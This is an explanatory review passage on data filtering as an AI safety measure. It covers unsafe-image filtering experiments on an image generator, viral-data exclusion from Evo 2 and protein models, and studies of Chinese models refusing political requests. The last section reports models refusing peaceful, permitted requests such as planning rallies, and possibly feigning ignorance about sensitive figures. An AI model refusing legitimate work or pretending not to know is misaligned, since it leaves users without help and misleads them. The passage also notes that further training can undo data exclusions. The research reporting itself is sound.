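Friedrich and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter image generator on up to about 8 million captioned pictures, varying the share that a classifier had labelled unsafe for content such as nudity, violence, hate and weapons. That share was 1.2% in the original collection. The researchers removed the unsafe pictures for one version and duplicated them for others.

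They then gave each model 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them meant to produce unsafe pictures. Finally, they fine-tuned each model on about 3,000 attractive pictures that four classifiers had all labelled safe. The table shows the share of outputs that the main classifier labelled unsafe.

| Unsafe training images | Unsafe output | After fine-tuning on safe images |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 25.3% |
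| 1.2% | 20.6% | 26.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 29.9% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 32.2% |

More unsafe training images led to more unsafe output, but with diminishing effect. The researchers summarised this with a curve, in which *p* is the percentage of unsafe training images:

unsafe output (%) = 16.6 + 10.6 × *p*^1.16 / (1.2^1.16 + *p*^1.16)

When *p* is 1.2, the fraction equals one half, so the unmodified collection already produces half of the maximum extra effect. A weak filter would therefore achieve little on a heavily contaminated collection. Cutting contamination from 9.6% to 5% lowered unsafe output by only 0.9 points, compared with 4 points for cutting it from 1.2% to zero.

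The share of unsafe images mattered more than their number. A model trained on a million images, 12,000 of them unsafe, produced about as much unsafe output as one trained on 8 million images, 96,000 of them unsafe. Putting all 96,000 into a set of a million images raised the rate of unsafe output to 26.2%. These models all trained for the same number of steps, so a higher share also meant that the model saw unsafe images more often. But training a model with 0.6% unsafe images for twice as long, which doubled how often it saw them, barely changed its rate, from 18.4% to 18.8%.

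On the 1,000 harmless prompts, all the models produced unsafe pictures about 1% of the time, whatever their training data. Filtering made a difference only when a prompt invited unsafe content. It had no measurable effect on picture quality.

### Why some unsafe output remains at 0%

The model trained without any pictures labelled unsafe still produced unsafe ones for about a sixth of the prompts. The classifier may have missed some unsafe training images, so the researchers kept only pictures that four different classifiers all labelled safe, which removed another 14.7% of the collection. They also tried real photographs instead of the original AI-generated pictures, and they changed the text encoder, which turns a prompt into numbers for the image generator.

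| Training images, all labelled safe | Text encoder | Unsafe output |
|---|---|---|
| Safe according to one classifier | T5-Gemma | 16.6% |
| Safe according to four classifiers | T5-Gemma | 13.6% |
| Real photographs, safe according to one classifier | T5-Gemma | 23.1% |
| Safe according to one classifier | CLIP | 14.7% |
| Safe according to one classifier | SafeCLIP | 9.6% |

Stricter filtering helped only a little. SafeCLIP, a version of the CLIP encoder trained to remove unsafe associations, helped more. The encoders were all pretrained on other data and stayed fixed during the experiment, so "0%" applies only to the images used to train the generator.

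Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the generator can combine elements of safe pictures into unsafe ones. For example, a model that has seen pictures of people, knives and red paint could draw a stabbing without having seen a picture of one. Their results fit this explanation but don't test it directly. The exact rate also depends on the classifier used, with the four classifiers' estimates for this model ranging from 9.2% to 19.3%.

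The effect also depended on the type of content. Raising the share of unsafe images from 0% to 9.6% nearly doubled the rate of nudity, from 2.7% to 5.1%. Across all the models, the rates of hate and self-harm were not significantly related to the share of unsafe images. A model may need examples to draw a naked body, whereas a humiliating scene can consist entirely of ordinary people and objects. Weapons and drugs made up 37.5% of the unsafe images in the original collection, but their rate rose by less than one percentage point.

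### Fine-tuning narrows the gap

Fine-tuning on safe pictures increased unsafe output in every model, and the gap between the 0% and 9.6% models narrowed from 9.8 to 6.9 points. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning made the models better at producing realistic pictures of all kinds, including unsafe ones. A developer therefore can't preserve the benefit of filtering just by keeping later data clean.

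The rise is better established than the narrowing. Across five training runs with different random starting points, the 0% model's average rate of unsafe output ranged from 14.5% to 19.3%. That spread is larger than the 2.9-point change in the gap, so the narrowing could be partly due to chance.

This experiment gives stronger evidence about cause than any comparison of released products, because the researchers controlled the training data. It doesn't show how filtering interacts with safety training. Nobody has run the equivalent of Li and colleagues' 4chan experiment on these image generators.

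### What Evo 2 can't model

Evo 2, first released in 2025, is a model of DNA that predicts the next letter of a genome much as a language model predicts the next word. Its larger version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. Because anyone can download the model, its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (a group that includes animals, plants and fungi) out of its training data. They kept those of viruses that infect bacteria.

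Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, found that the model was poor at predicting the genomes of the excluded viruses. Its estimates of how mutations affect protein function agreed reasonably well with laboratory measurements for bacterial and human proteins, but showed no correlation with them for proteins from viruses that infect humans. When the researchers tried to generate such viral proteins with the model, the results were effectively random.

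These tests show that Evo 2 is weak on the excluded viruses, but they don't show how much of the weakness comes from the exclusion because, as with Apertus, there is no matching model trained with the omitted data included. Viruses evolve quickly and differ greatly from one another, so they would probably have been difficult for the model even if they had been in the training data.

In a controlled comparison, Maiwald and colleagues trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters to fill in missing parts of protein sequences, with and without viral proteins in the training data. At 3 billion parameters, leaving out viral proteins lowered the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations by 0.124 for viral proteins and hardly changed it for others.

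The effect of filtering grew with model size, as it did in Rathi and Radford's medical experiments. Between the smallest and largest models, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but only 0.071 with it, about a third as much. For other proteins, the gains were almost identical, at 0.232 without filtering and 0.231 with it.

The results behind these averages vary widely. Most of the decline in the ability to predict mutations came from one family of viruses. The researchers trained each model only once, and they measured skill with viral proteins, which is not the same as the ability to cause harm.

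Further training on the excluded sequences restored almost all of the missing performance, using far less computation than pretraining. Larger models needed more computation, but the researchers still conclude that filtering alone is not a robust safeguard. They suggest controlling access to the models or to sensitive data as well. Brixi and colleagues had also cautioned that later training for a specific task might bypass Evo 2's exclusions.

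### The cost to defensive research

A model that can't predict the effects of mutations in human viruses is of little use for designing vaccines or tracking new variants. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses*, which describes a specialised model called LucaVirus, says that technical and biosafety problems have limited the use of Evo and similar models in virology. This is evidence that leaving data out has hindered useful work, but it doesn't show how much work was prevented or how much of the difficulty is technical.

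According to *Protein Set Transformer*, the open version of the protein model ESM3 was also trained without viral sequences. The public website for AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, blocks requests about certain viral proteins. Blocking requests is easier to reverse for approved researchers than leaving data out of training, because the developer can change the website's rules without retraining the model.

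Some researchers have decided that the benefits of including human viruses outweigh the risks. *Extending protein language models to a viral genomic scale* describes models trained partly on human pathogens. Their developers consider them less risky than Evo because they summarise existing sequences for analysis and don't write complete new ones. Leaving human viruses out of one model's training data therefore doesn't keep the ability to model them out of all models, although it may keep it out of those best suited to designing new sequences.

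Narrower filters might preserve more of a model's defensive and harmless uses. In Maiwald and colleagues' 650-million-parameter model, removing all viral proteins and their close relatives cut 4.8% of the data and raised the average prediction loss on viral proteins by 0.161. Removing only proteins from viruses that infect humans cut 0.11% of the data and raised that loss by 0.102. Narrower filters did most of their damage to predictions about the virus families they removed. A developer mainly concerned about human disease could therefore keep plant viruses in the training data and still get much of the intended effect.

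Evo 2's developers also released their training data, so outsiders can check what was left out. *The time window before biological AI spreads* warns that outsiders can't easily judge what a model can do when its training data is secret or state-controlled.

### Political answers from Chinese models

China has regulated generative AI services since 2023. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) explains that providers must restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. These requirements apply to what a service produces, so a company could meet them by removing political text before pretraining, training the model to refuse, or blocking answers on its own website. A user may not be able to tell which method the company used.

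Liu and colleagues tested ten models from China, the United States and the open-weight community. They set the same requests in China, a foreign country and a fictional place. The Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the setting was China. In another experiment, they varied whether a request involved organising people and whether it supported the government. The first factor had a larger effect on the Chinese models, which often refused to help with peaceful rallies in support of the government.

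Missing knowledge is a weak explanation for this pattern. Organising a peaceful rally takes much the same skills anywhere, so a model that can plan one for a fictional city probably has most of the knowledge it needs to plan one for Shanghai. Liu and colleagues also found that models could distinguish criticism from attempts to organise people, even when they refused to help with either.

This makes refusal training or a similar safeguard the more likely cause. But companies in different countries use different data, designs and post-training, and Liu and colleagues say their experiments can't identify which of these produced the refusals. The difference between settings also appeared in open-weight models, so software on a company's website is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

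Training data may still influence the answers that models do give. Liu and colleagues cite research by Waight and colleagues, who found state-controlled media in training collections and showed that training on it can make a model describe leaders and institutions more favourably. That slant comes from text that is present, but removing independent reporting could have a similar effect by giving state media a larger share of what remains, though neither study tests this.

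Researchers who count refusals can also mistake ignorance for censorship. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), which examined answers about political figures, sometimes counted "I don't know this person" as a refusal. That answer could be honest, or the model could have learned to feign ignorance about sensitive people. Refusal rates also varied with the language of the question, and the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused especially often in Russian. If a model describes a politician in English but refuses to in Russian, missing knowledge is probably not the reason.

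The open-book test from *Deep Ignorance* could help separate the two causes. Researchers would ask a model about a censored event, then ask again with an accurate account of it in the prompt. A model that only lacked the facts should now be able to answer, while one trained to avoid the subject should still refuse or change the topic. Outsiders could run this test on open-weight models on their own computers, avoiding the filters on a company's website.
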